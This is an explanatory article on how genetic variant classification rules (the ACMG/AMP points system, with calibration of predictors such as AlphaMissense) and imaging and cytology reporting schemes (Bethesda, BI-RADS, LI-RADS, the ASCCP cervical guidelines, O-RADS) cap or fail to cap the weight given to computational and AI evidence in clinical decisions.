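The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published the standard recommendations for classifying genetic variants in 2015. They list 28 criteria, each covering one kind of evidence, such as how common the variant is in the population, how the altered protein behaves in an experiment, or what software predicts. The combined evidence places the variant in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic, or pathogenic (disease-causing).

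*The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) sets out the points version of the rules, which Sean Tavtigian and colleagues derived in 2018 and 2020. Supporting evidence earns 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8. Evidence that the variant is harmless earns negative points. A variant with a total of 6 to 9 points is classified as likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more as pathogenic.

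Adding points is a way of applying Bayes' rule. Each point multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic by about 2.08. The usual starting assumption is a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which gives these results:

| Total points | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the variant is pathogenic | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1/18.7 | 0.6% | Benign |
| −1 | 1/2.08 | 5% | Likely benign |
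| 0 | 1 | 10% | Uncertain significance |
| 1 | 2.08 | 19% | Uncertain significance |
| 2 | 4.33 | 32% | Uncertain significance |
| 4 | 18.7 | 68% | Uncertain significance |
| 6 | 81 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| 8 | 350 | 97% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | about 1,500 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

These probabilities describe the variant and don't directly measure the patient's risk. Laner distinguishes classifying a variant from interpreting it in a particular person, and the ACMG/AMP rules cover only classification. A woman can carry a variant that certainly causes cancer in some people and never develop cancer herself. Her doctor still has to weigh her own risk against the harm of surgery, but a variant normally has to be in one of the top two classes to be the basis for preventive surgery.

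Under the 2015 recommendations, a computer prediction could count only as supporting evidence, the weakest strength, however extreme the score. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, and a variant needs 6 to be classified as likely pathogenic. Laboratories also had to consult more than one program and could count the prediction only if all the programs agreed.

### Turning a score into points

In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (2022), Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues tested whether some scores should count for more than 1 point. ClinGen is a US-funded consortium that develops standards for interpreting genes and variants. The researchers used 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified in ClinVar, a public archive. They left out uncertain variants and, as far as they could, variants used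 to train the programs.

The researchers calculated a separate probability at every score, instead of one average for all high scores, because higher scores can justify more weight. For a score of 0.9, for example, they gathered at least 100 classified variants with scores close to 0.9 and counted how many were pathogenic. Pathogenic variants are overrepresented in ClinVar, so the researchers reweighted the counts to match a realistic prior. They estimated this prior from 363,894 rare variants in gnomAD, a database of sequences from the general population, and got 4.41%, less than half the usual 10%.

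They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty in each probability. A score earns a given number of points only if the low-end probability estimates for that score and every higher score meet the required level.

With the lower prior, each point requires stronger evidence. To count as strong, evidence must multiply the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 33.5 if the variant starts at a 4.41% probability, compared with 18.7 if it starts at 10%. Strong evidence raises the probability from 4.41% to 61%.

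Four of the thirteen programs (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) could give strong evidence that a variant was pathogenic, but none could give very strong evidence. The researchers checked the result on 9,114 other variants that had entered ClinVar by December 2020. In that set, strong scores from the four programs had likelihood ratios of 39 to 57, all above the 33.5 required for strong evidence. ClinGen then recommended letting a prediction count for up to 4 points.

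The study also showed that cut-offs chosen by developers can be badly misleading. The widely used program CADD flags variants that score 20 or more. But a variant that scored exactly 20 was much less likely to be pathogenic than a typical rare variant. Its likelihood ratio was 0.157, which counts as moderate evidence that a variant is benign. At this cut-off, CADD flagged 65% of the rare variants in gnomAD, about fifteen times the estimated share that are pathogenic.

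### AlphaMissense

Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* that developers have built more than 400 programs to predict the effects of variants. They applied the same method to several newer programs, including AlphaMissense, a neural network from Google DeepMind that scores missense variants from 0 to 1. The probabilities in the table are based on the 4.41% prior.

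| AlphaMissense score | Points | Probability of being pathogenic that the score must meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.070 or less | −3 | at most 0.3% |
| 0.071–0.099 | −2 | at most 0.8% |
| 0.100–0.169 | −1 | at most 1.9% |
| 0.170–0.791 | 0 | none |
| 0.792–0.905 | 1 | at least 10% |
| 0.906–0.971 | 2 | at least 21% |
| 0.972–0.989 | 3 | at least 39% |
| 0.990 or more | 4 | at least 61% |

AlphaMissense's developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564, but a variant earns its first point only at 0.792 and needs at least 0.990 for 4 points. A variant scoring 0.8 may have only about a 10% chance of being pathogenic, so the score can't be read as a probability.

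AlphaMissense's developers reported that it classified 32% of all missense variants as "likely pathogenic". Bergquist and colleagues object that the term has a different meaning in clinical classification, where it implies a 90% probability that a variant is pathogenic. If a laboratory copied the developers' label into a report, a doctor could infer that probability from a score that provides no evidence for it.

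### What the highest score can do

With a 10% prior, the 4 points from a strong prediction raise the odds that a variant is pathogenic from 1:9 to 18.7:9, a probability of about 68%. The likely pathogenic class requires 90%, so a prediction alone cannot place a variant there. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* that a variant with one strong prediction and no other evidence stays in the uncertain class.

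The probability also stays below 90% under other reasonable assumptions. A likelihood ratio of 33.5 gives 61% with the calibrators' own prior and 79% with a 10% prior. With the 10% prior, even the highest ratio in the 2022 check, 57, gives only 86%. A ratio of 33.5 would need a prior above about 21% to reach 90%. A doctor might reasonably start higher than that for a patient with textbook symptoms, but the points system starts every variant from the same prior and scores symptoms separately.

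Even with the cap, a prediction can change a variant's class. Suppose a variant scores 0.995 on AlphaMissense, for 4 points, and its occurrence in several relatives with the disease counts as supporting evidence, for 1 more. The total of 5 points corresponds to an 81% probability that the variant is pathogenic, so it is still classed as uncertain. A laboratory experiment then provides moderate evidence that the protein is damaged, which raises the total to 7 points, or 95%, and makes the variant likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, the total would have been 3, so the software changed the class and perhaps the decision about surgery. The cap ensures that at least 2 of the points needed for a likely pathogenic classification come from other evidence.

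To protect that guarantee, Pejaver and colleagues recommend a second limit, a joint maximum of 4 points for a computer prediction and the hotspot criterion. This criterion, one of the 28, gives up to 2 points to a variant in a mutation hotspot or a critical part of the protein. Predictors already draw on much of the same information, such as how little that part of the protein has changed during evolution. Without the limit, a top prediction plus a hotspot would total exactly 6 points, enough for likely pathogenic, although the evidence largely overlaps.

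*Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of variants in the heart gene SCN5A, applies this limit in analyses with REVEL and with AlphaMissense, where prediction and hotspot evidence together count as strong evidence at most.

### One predictor, chosen in advance

A laboratory that counted top predictions from two programs separately would reach 8 points, enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic without any evidence from a patient or an experiment. But the programs' errors are not independent. BayesDel and REVEL even use scores from other predictors as inputs, so counting both REVEL and one of its components would count some of the same evidence twice.

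The older practice of requiring agreement between several programs doesn't solve this. Pejaver and colleagues tested three of the most popular programs, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, in every combination. Their scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.67. When all the programs in a combination scored a variant at or slightly beyond their developers' cut-offs, their agreement didn't reach even supporting strength. Agreement at higher scores might still be informative, but nobody can assign it points without calibrating the combination.

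A laboratory could also run several programs and report only the highest result. Each of the four recommended programs gives strong evidence of pathogenicity for 1.4% to 1.7% of rare variants in gnomAD. If there were no overlap between these sets of variants, using the highest of the four results could raise the share as high as 6%, which is more than the estimated share of variants that are pathogenic. The calibration would no longer apply, because it assumes that the laboratory uses one program throughout.

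Laboratories should choose one predictor before they see its scores, and preferably before they see any other evidence. They may choose different predictors for different genes if good evidence supports it. Using predictors that incorporate a variant's frequency in the population risks counting the same evidence twice, because frequency already earns points under other criteria. The calibration excluded such predictors.

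### Does the cap waste good evidence?

The old limit of 1 point wasted evidence. Stenton and colleagues say that the 2015 rules gave predictors too little weight, and Bergquist and colleagues consider the best predictions comparable to laboratory experiments for some variants. Predictions exist for nearly every possible missense variant, while experiments and family studies are slow and often impossible. A low limit therefore leaves many patients with an uncertain result.

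Some laboratories worried that allowing 4 points for a computer prediction would make too many variants look dangerous. To check, Stenton and colleagues examined the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median person had 75.5 rare missense variants in genes known to cause disease. With each of the four recommended programs, a median of one of these variants per person earned 4 points, and three to five earned 2.

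If a strong prediction were enough for a diagnosis, one such prediction per person would mean that the software alone could diagnose a typical patient in this group. Laboratories had submitted classifications to ClinVar for 54–72% of the variants with strong predictions, depending on the program. Of these classified variants, only 12–29% were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, while 63–79% were uncertain or disputed and 7–10% were benign or likely benign. Most of the uncertain variants may still turn out to be harmful.

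Bergquist and colleagues argue that no single kind of evidence can settle a rare variant's role, since the only finding that can classify a variant alone is that it is too common in the population to cause the disease. They therefore reject as "inappropriate and unachievable" the benchmark that a program should make a genetic diagnosis alone, which developers of new predictors often imply when they say that no program is yet reliable enough to do so. On this view, the cap on computer predictions is much like the limits on other kinds of evidence.

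That is a good argument for requiring several kinds of evidence, but it doesn't explain why the maximum should be 4 points. The maximum comes from the calibration, in which no program reached the next level for pathogenicity. A future program with a likelihood ratio above 1,124 would earn 8 points by the same method, which is enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. The cap therefore depends partly on how good current programs are. Laboratories that never want software alone to determine a classification need a separate rule to prevent it.

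The maximum weight could also be too high. The calibration used ClinVar classifications as the correct answers, on the assumption that predictions had played little part in them. If laboratories had relied on the programs to classify those variants, the programs would look more accurate than they are. Stenton and colleagues also warn that variants classified in the past may not resemble those that laboratories will classify in future. They ask laboratories to record which program and version they used so that researchers can check.

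A single set of intervals for thousands of genes will also be too strict for some genes and too lenient for others. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* describes how researchers calibrated AlphaMissense for TSC2, a gene involved in tuberous sclerosis, and applied the result to 340 missense variants seen at the testing company Ambry Genetics. Calibrating for a single gene works only if it has enough classified variants. In *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification*, Pejaver, Sharma and colleagues describe a program that automates such calibrations, and they expect predictions to have a more prominent role in future.

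### The draft of version 4

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are preparing version 4 of the rules. It keeps the five classes and makes the points system official. ACMG (2025) divides the evidence into observations of people and "predictive and functional" data, which range from computer predictions to experiments.

The draft caps scores at several nested levels. According to ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a laboratory adds up the scores within each group of evidence, reduces any sum above the group's maximum to that maximum, and rounds fractions down. The result then counts as one score in the next group up. For example, a group with a maximum of 5 and scores of 3 and 4 would contribute 5. This extends the logic of the joint limit on predictions and hotspots to all the evidence, so that overlapping findings cannot add up to more than their group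 allows.

The profile gives no maximum for a predictor's score. The calibrations already fit the new points scale, which suggests a limit of 4 points for the programs tested so far, but other evidence can raise the total for the predictive group. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial in which laboratories classified 30 variants under the draft. One missense variant with only predictive data was expected to score 8 points, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic.

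So under the draft, a variant can reach the class that supports surgery without an experiment or any observation of patients with that variant. The poster doesn't define "predictive data", which may include known pathogenic variants at the same position in the protein, so one program's score may not have been enough. Still, the draft weakens Bergquist and colleagues' argument that a rare variant always needs several kinds of evidence. Zifo's *ACMG V4 Draft Preview* (2025), a blog post by a software and services company, reports that one evidence code can be enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic under the draft, while the existing rules require at least two. It adds that the draft requires at least moderate evidence linking the gene itself to the disease.

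The limits are much looser for benign predictions. In the draft, a total of −1 point makes a variant likely benign, so an AlphaMissense score of 0.169 or less could be enough if there is no other evidence. Biesecker and colleagues' trial included a variant with only predictive data and a total of −1. All 26 classifications were likely benign, but 42% of the curators disagreed with their own result, compared with 8% for the variant with 8 points. A wrong benign result may go unnoticed for years because the patient will not be offered extra screening or surgery, as with cervical slides that software files as normal.

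Version 4 is not yet a final standard. ClinGen's *v4 Pilot Calculator UI* (2026) dates the start of the third pilot phase to 14 July 2026, and ClinGen warns on the calculator that it is not for clinical use. Caps protect patients only if laboratories' software applies them correctly, and on 21 July the developers fixed an error in the notation for predictive and functional data, which had been adding up values from before the cap. Two days later they added a further cap for evidence about splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins its RNA copy of a gene.

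### Surgery after an uncertain result

People can get around the cap at two points, first when they add up the evidence and later when they act on the report. In one of Laner's examples of unjustified classifications, a variant was labelled likely pathogenic although its evidence came to 2 points at best, and one of the three items was a computer prediction that the variant was benign. Laner advises laboratories never to adopt a class uncritically from AI interpretation software, but to look for the underlying evidence. Such software applies the criteria and suggests a final class, so a limit on the prediction alone does not limit how much weight a user gives to the suggested class.

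An uncertain variant can have anywhere from a 10% to a 90% probability of being pathogenic, and the points system does not prevent a surgeon or patient from treating it as a positive result when deciding whether to operate. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), warns that people who misread uncertain variants as the cause of disease may receive inappropriate care. It gives no figure for how many women have had their breasts or ovaries removed for this reason. A simple count of operations after uncertain results would overstate the problem, because some of these women have a cancer or a family history that could justify surgery whatever the variant turns out to be. A useful study would have to compare women with uncertain results to similar women whose tests found nothing.

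Many patients face this risk. Mighton and colleagues report that about a third of reports from multigene panels, which test many genes at once, include an uncertain variant. Of the uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify, 75–95% move towards benign. If surgeons operated on 100 women because of variants that were later reclassified, the new evidence would weaken the case for surgery in 75 to 95 of them. Uncertain results are also more common in people whose ancestry groups are underrepresented in genetic research, so these patients are more likely to be harmed by a misreading.

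To reduce the risk, the voluntary ACMG statement recommends reporting uncertain results to patients with symptoms only if the gene fits the disease. It generally recommends against reporting them to people without symptoms, including those in population screening for cancer risk, though a family history that strongly suggests a genetic cause can justify an exception. It also recommends that laboratories suggest ways to resolve the uncertainty, such as testing the patient's parents or affected relatives, and update the report if the variant's classification changes.

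Mighton and colleagues also want laboratories to divide the uncertain class into low, middle and high, and to draw attention to the high group. This would help doctors set aside variants that probably don't matter. But in Biesecker and colleagues' trial, a variant with 4 points was expected to fall into the high group, and an AlphaMissense score of 0.990 earns 4 points. A computer prediction could therefore put a variant into the high group without any other evidence. The ACMG statement allows laboratories to consider reporting this group in population testing for highly actionable conditions, if the person gives explicit consent and has genetic counselling. If a prediction alone had put the variant there, the counsellor would have to explain that it is still uncertain and that the only evidence that it causes disease came from software.

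## How reporting categories tie a reading to an action

In most imaging and cytology reports, a radiologist or pathologist chooses one of a few fixed categories, each with a recommended next step. These reports have no points total like the one that limits computer predictions in genetics. If everyone follows the scheme, an automated reading can change a patient's care only by changing the category. Its influence therefore depends on the rules for assigning each category, which differ a lot between schemes.

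### The Bethesda system for thyroid samples

Most lumps in the thyroid gland are benign. To check a worrying one, a doctor draws out some cells through a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. Many countries report the result with the Bethesda system. Its third edition, described in *The 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (2023), has six categories. Suzuki and Bychkov (2025), in *Bethesda system diagnostic categories*, give these figures:

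| Category | Risk of malignancy | Usual management | Share of nodules operated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondiagnostic | 10–13% | Repeat the sample, unless the lump is a pure cyst | 7–15% |
| Benign | Under 3% | Follow-up based on ultrasound | 10% |
| Atypia of undetermined significance (AUS) | 13–30% | Repeat the sample or do a molecular test | 43–65% |
| Follicular neoplasm | 23–34% | Remove half the thyroid or do a molecular test | 42–45% |
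| Suspicious for malignancy | 74% | Usually surgery | 70% |
| Malignant | 97–100% | Usually surgery | 65–80% |

Surgery can be an option even when a lump is probably benign. Surgeons remove a follicular neoplasm partly to find out whether it is cancer. The risk of cancer is 23–34%, so they remove two or three benign lumps for each cancer.

The categories are defined by how the cells look, which limits the effect of a program that reads anything other than the slide. For example, if an AUS nodule has a 20% risk of cancer and a program reading the ultrasound gives a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9, the risk rises to about 69%, close to that of the "suspicious" category. But the cells look the same, so the category remains AUS and the usual next step remains a repeat sample or a molecular test. A program that reads the slide itself could affect the category, because it could influence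 how the cells are judged.

To be adequate, a sample must also have at least six groups of clearly visible follicular cells, with ten or more cells in each. Pathologists can still put a sparse sample in a higher category if they see abnormal cells, but not on the basis of a high score alone.

In practice, the category only partly determines the action. Surgeons operate on about as many AUS nodules as follicular neoplasms, although surgery is not the usual first step for AUS. Some of these operations probably follow a second sample or a molecular test.

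The risks are also less certain than they appear in the table. Pathologists can confirm cancer only in nodules that surgeons remove, and surgeons tend to remove the more worrying ones. If they remove 50 of 100 AUS nodules and find 20 cancers, the risk is 40% among the removed nodules but could be as low as 20% among all of them. The risks also depend on what pathologists count as cancer. If they stop counting one very mild type of tumour, the risk in the "suspicious" category falls from 74% to 65%. Sources differ too. For the benign category, Suzuki and Bychkov put the risk at under 3%, while Empendium's *Diagnostic categories in cytology of the thyroid gland* gives 0–7%. Suzuki and Bychkov advise hospitals to calculate their own risks, which would also help anyone who wants to combine a category with a software score.

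### BI-RADS stops at the biopsy

In BI-RADS, the breast imaging scheme, a radiologist describes a finding with terms from a fixed list, such as the one in the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025). The radiologist then selects a category. Categories 1 and 2 mean routine screening, category 3 means an early repeat scan, and categories 4 and 5 mean a biopsy. Category 6 is for cancer already confirmed by biopsy. US mammogram reports must state the category in standard words, and the American College of Radiology (2024) warns that a number alone is not enough.

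BI-RADS recommends a biopsy for both category 4, which starts just above a 2% risk of cancer, and category 5, which starts at 95%. Even the highest AI score therefore cannot justify anything beyond a biopsy.

The newest edition, v2025, makes a narrow exception for MRI. A suspicious finding near a proven cancer can share the cancer's category 6 without being biopsied. The finding must be within 2 cm of the cancer, must not extend the affected area by more than 2 cm, and must not be expected to change treatment, for example by leading to much larger surgery.

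The new edition of BI-RADS does little to define the role of AI. The list of major changes in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) has no entry on AI. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) reviews the edition, describes no rule for AI, and finds the overall category structure unchanged. The teaching website Radiology Assistant gives a report layout that matches the new edition and lists AI among the "supplemental tools used" in the technique section. Radiologists can therefore disclose that they used AI, but these sources give no rule for how much its score should count.

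BI-RADS does have such a rule for some other evidence. The new edition adds a mass's brightness on T2 MRI images as an optional descriptor. Minichetti and colleagues say this brightness can support a benign reading but should not override the mass's shape and margins. A similar rule could apply to an AI score.

Audits may also fail to show what AI contributed. The new edition introduces the "method of detection", which records what first led to a cancer diagnosis. According to Bahl, Aminololama-Shakeri and colleagues (2025), the three options are screening, detection by a patient or health worker, and neither of these. If a radiologist would have read a mammogram as normal but changed her mind because of AI, the method of detection would still be "screening".

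Future editions of BI-RADS may go further. Linda Moy, a radiologist on the college's breast imaging commission, has presented ideas for integrating AI into the system. She says in AuntMinnie's *The future of BI-RADS includes AI* that BI-RADS updates lag behind advances in AI.

### The liver scheme limits supporting evidence

Under BI-RADS, a biopsy can confirm cancer before treatment, but doctors often diagnose hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer, from a scan alone. The cancer can look distinctive on scans of patients with cirrhosis or chronic hepatitis B, and a biopsy can cause bleeding or occasionally spread cancer cells. The American College of Radiology's liver scheme, LI-RADS, grades lesions in these high-risk patients from LR-1 (definitely benign) to LR-5 (definitely hepatocellular carcinoma). A patient with an LR-5 lesion can be treated for cancer without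 a biopsy.

The 2018 rules for CT and MRI therefore restrict which lesions qualify as LR-5. A lesion of 2 cm or more must brighten in a particular way soon after an injection of contrast dye. It must also have at least one other major feature, which can be "washout" (losing the brightness faster than the surrounding liver), a visible capsule, or rapid growth. The rules are stricter for smaller lesions.

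Radiologists may also use supporting features, which LI-RADS calls ancillary features, such as fat inside the lesion. These can raise or lower a lesion by one category, but no number of them can raise it from LR-4 to LR-5. For an LR-4 lesion, doctors usually discuss whether to do a biopsy.

The 2018 rules do not list an AI score as a supporting feature. If they did, the same limit would prevent a score from qualifying a lesion for treatment without a biopsy. The limit depends on the type of finding, not on who or what detects it. If a program marks washout in a lesion and a radiologist agrees, that finding counts fully towards LR-5. The limit would therefore restrict a program that outputs "92% chance of cancer" much more than one that marks major features, even if both used the same neural network.

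### US cervical guidelines use total risk

The US consensus guidelines on abnormal cervical screening results, published by the professional society ASCCP in 2020, work differently. They set thresholds for a patient's immediate risk of CIN3+, which means severe precancer or cancer:

| Immediate risk of CIN3+ | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Under 4% | Repeat testing, at an interval that depends on five-year risk |
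| 4–24% | Colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, usually with biopsies |
| 25–59% | Either colposcopy with biopsy or treatment without a prior biopsy |
| 60% or more | Treatment without a prior biopsy preferred |

The option to treat without a biopsy is for patients aged 25 or over who are not pregnant. The guidelines tie actions to risk so that new tests can be added without new rules. Once researchers have measured the risk that follows each result of a new test, clinicians can apply the existing thresholds. A test that stains cervical cells for two proteins was added to the guidelines this way in 2024.

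This approach treats different tests consistently, but it sets no limit on how much any one of them can contribute. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises a patient's risk from 25% (odds of 1:3) to 60% (odds of 3:2). A patient at 4% would need a ratio of 36 to reach 60%. If the guidelines accepted an AI test with ratios this high, its score could make treatment without a biopsy the preferred option. The main protection would be the quality of the validation study, and an error in that study would matter even more in clinics that treat women at the screening visit.

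LI-RADS, the liver scheme, requires several findings, which helps if a program gets one of them wrong with high confidence but may also limit the influence of a very accurate program. The cervical guidelines would give that program's results full weight, but they would give the same weight to results from a program whose accuracy had fallen since its validation study.

### Small changes near a boundary

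A scheme with few categories puts many different scores in the same category. Masses with a 60% and a 90% chance of cancer both fall in BI-RADS category 4, and both lead to a biopsy. Near a boundary between categories, however, a tiny difference in score can change the action.

A likelihood ratio of just 1.35 would raise a breast lesion's risk of cancer from 1.5% to above 2%, into the range for biopsy. A single point of evidence in genetic variant classification has a higher ratio, about 2.08. AI could therefore still change some decisions under a strict limit on its weight, as long as the limit allowed useful evidence.

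The radiologist who assigns the category is a weak safeguard in such cases. Moy says earlier studies found moderate variability between readers for lesions in categories 3 and 4, on either side of the biopsy boundary. If two radiologists could reasonably disagree about a lesion, an AI mark may determine which category it gets.

Some radiologists also use categories in ways the scheme did not intend. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that category 3 should be a very small part of a practice, but many radiologists are surprised to find it "running 20 percent or 30 percent", apparently of their cases. The new BI-RADS edition adds the outcomes of lesions first placed in category 3 to its basic audit, which should help radiologists notice when they overuse the category.

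A boundary can also move when the evidence about a finding changes. Earlier BI-RADS editions generally put a solitary widened milk duct in category 4A, which means a biopsy. Minichetti and colleagues report that the finding can now be category 2 in a woman with no symptoms or other suspicious features. A program trained on older reports might keep marking these ducts as suspicious until its developers update it.

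In thyroid ultrasound, the boundaries between categories depend on which version of the TIRADS scheme a hospital uses. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes American, European, Korean and Chinese versions with different criteria and recommendations. A program that reproduces one version's categories could therefore suggest the wrong action in a hospital that follows another.

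### AI categories outside the scheme

Many programs have their own categories. Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, gives each examination a score from 1 to 98. Its manufacturer calls scores up to 42 "low", 43 to 74 "intermediate" and 75 or more "elevated". None of these corresponds to a BI-RADS category, so the radiologist has to decide what "elevated" means for the patient.

It may even be unclear whether a result is positive. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) shows a mammogram that a radiologist placed in BI-RADS category 1, the normal category. A commercial AI system rated it "intermediate", which could count as positive or negative depending on the threshold. The woman was not diagnosed with breast cancer in the following year.

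An AI program's labels can also conflict with BI-RADS. Breast AI, a program for breast ultrasound, outputs a risk of malignancy and calls anything up to 40% "low". In BI-RADS, a risk above 2% is enough for a biopsy. A doctor who relied on the label might send home a patient whose score of 30%, taken literally, would warrant a biopsy.

Malherbe, Benn and Botha (2026), in *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification*, studied the program in 1,129 women at five South African sites. Their figures show that the percentages were not reliable probabilities:

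| Breast AI category | Women | Confirmed cancers | Share with confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 508 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Moderate (41–55%) | 211 | 10 | 4.7% |
| High (56–100%) | 410 | 392 | 95.6% |

Fewer than 5% of the women with scores of 41–55% had a confirmed cancer. The true figure could be higher, because clinicians referred only 417 women for further tests and the study counted the others as free of cancer without long-term follow-up. The paper also gives two sets of category boundaries, one starting the high category at 56% and the other at 71%, so a score of 60% could be either "high" or "moderate". Because the categories are defined inconsistently, a hospital cannot safely match them to BI-RADS.

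### The same label after breast surgery

A label can also be accurate on average but misleading for a particular group. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms read with Transpara at Johns Hopkins between August 2024 and February 2025. It compared women who had had breast surgery, women with only a biopsy clip (a small marker left in the breast after a biopsy), and a reference group with neither. The radiologists could see the AI output but made the decisions themselves.

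The likelihood ratios in the last row follow from the study's counts.

| | Reference | Breast surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers per 1,000 mammograms | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Share rated "elevated" | 3.1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Cancers found by radiologists per 1,000 "elevated" mammograms | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| False-positive rate of "elevated" | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
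| Likelihood ratio of "elevated" | 18 | 7 | 6 |

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so a different prior probability does not explain the gap. The label was weaker evidence of cancer in the women with surgery or clips because Transpara detected cancers about as well in these women but raised more than twice as many false alarms at the "elevated" level. Scars can look like the distorted tissue around a cancer, and clips can attract attention or hide what is next to them.

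The manufacturer's guide gives an expected rate of 167 cancers per 1,000 mammograms that the AI labels "elevated". A radiologist who applied this figure to a woman with a surgical scar would overestimate her risk more than threefold. BI-RADS would not correct the error, because it does not specify how to adjust an AI label for earlier surgery.

The estimates for the two smaller groups are imprecise because their "elevated" mammograms included only nine cancers after surgery and eight with clips, counting those the radiologists missed. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 25 to 94 per 1,000, but are still clearly below the reference group's interval of 111 to 166. The study covers one program at one institution, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

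An "elevated" label also applies to the whole examination, while a biopsy needs a specific target. Of the 18 cancers the radiologists missed, ten were in examinations that Transpara had rated intermediate or elevated. In seven of the ten, it had marked a different part of the breast from where doctors later found the cancer, so a biopsy of the marked area would probably have missed it.

### Using AI to cancel a biopsy

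A single category assigned by people can also cover different risks in different groups of patients. The malignancy rate of biopsied BI-RADS 4A lesions was 8.8% in one hospital's series, but Wang and colleagues report that it may be as low as 2.7% in women under 35. In a multicentre group of patients, only 70.9% of 4A lesions were confirmed as benign, which suggests a risk well above the category's 10% limit.

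Some developers use AI to lower 4A lesions to category 3, which replaces the biopsy with a repeat scan. For a lesion with an 8.8% risk, a negative reading needs a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 or less to lower the risk to 2%. The hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a negative likelihood ratio of 0.11, so it could cancel the biopsy of a typical 4A lesion. BI-RADS has no specific limit to prevent this.

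The evidence for letting a model downgrade lesions is still thin. If the published percentages apply to all 458 cases in the study that Wang and colleagues describe, the model downgraded about 273 lesions, of which about four (1.5%) were malignant. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.7%, so the study cannot show that the true risk is below the 2% limit. If the true risk is 1.5%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 downgraded lesions to bring the upper end of the interval below 2%.

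*Emerging AI Mammography Model May Enhance Clarity* (Hall, 2025) describes a larger retrospective study of more than 12,000 Asian women. In that study, an AI model moved over 83% of the false positives in BI-RADS categories 3 and 4 to benign categories. This could spare many women a biopsy or repeat scan, but the figure covers only women without cancer. The model's safety depends on how many cancers it would also move to benign categories.

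The category a lesion moves to matters too. A woman whose lesion moves from 4A to 3 has another scan within months, so doctors have a chance to catch a mistake. If software moves the lesion to category 2, she returns to routine screening and may wait a year or more. A scheme could therefore let AI lower a lesion by one step, as LI-RADS does with supporting features, but not remove follow-up. Wang and colleagues report that cancers are rare among category 3 lesions (0.39% within two years in large datasets), but that rate might not hold for lesions that AI moved down from 4A.

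### When a language model chooses the category

Software can also assign the category. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, gave two language models the written ultrasound reports of 215 women at a Chinese hospital, which described 295 masses in or near the ovaries. The models had to assign each mass a category from O-RADS, the American College of Radiology's scheme for such masses, and recommend what to do next.

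O-RADS category 2 means a cancer risk below 1%, category 3 from 1% to under 10%, category 4 from 10% to under 50%, and category 5 at least 50%. Categories 4 and 5 normally involve a specialist in gynaecological cancer. Three senior radiologists set the correct category by consensus.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| Category 2 or 3 masses raised to category 4 | 46 of 163 (28%) | 70 of 163 (43%) |
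| Category 4 or 5 masses lowered to category 2 or 3 | 6 of 132 (5%) | 5 of 132 (4%) |
| Reasonable management advice | 66.4% | 58.0% |

Both models overestimated risk far more often than they underestimated it. If a clinic followed their categories, many women with low-risk masses would see a cancer specialist unnecessarily, and some might have more extensive surgery than they need. O-RADS would not prevent this, because it ties the action to the category even when the category is wrong.

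The models also did not always pair reasonable advice with the correct category. GPT-4 gave reasonable advice for 171 masses but the correct category for only 156, so at least 15 masses had reasonable advice despite a wrong or missing category. This may be harmless if neighbouring categories share some recommendations, but it shows that the model did not simply look up the action for each category. Ordinary software could do that lookup reliably once someone had confirmed the category.

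The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had only the text while the radiologists also had the images. All the women had surgery, so their masses were probably more worrying than those seen in an ordinary clinic. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are also old by 2026 standards, and newer models may do better. But even a model that always followed the written report correctly would repeat any mistake in it.

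### What a scheme needs to work as a cap

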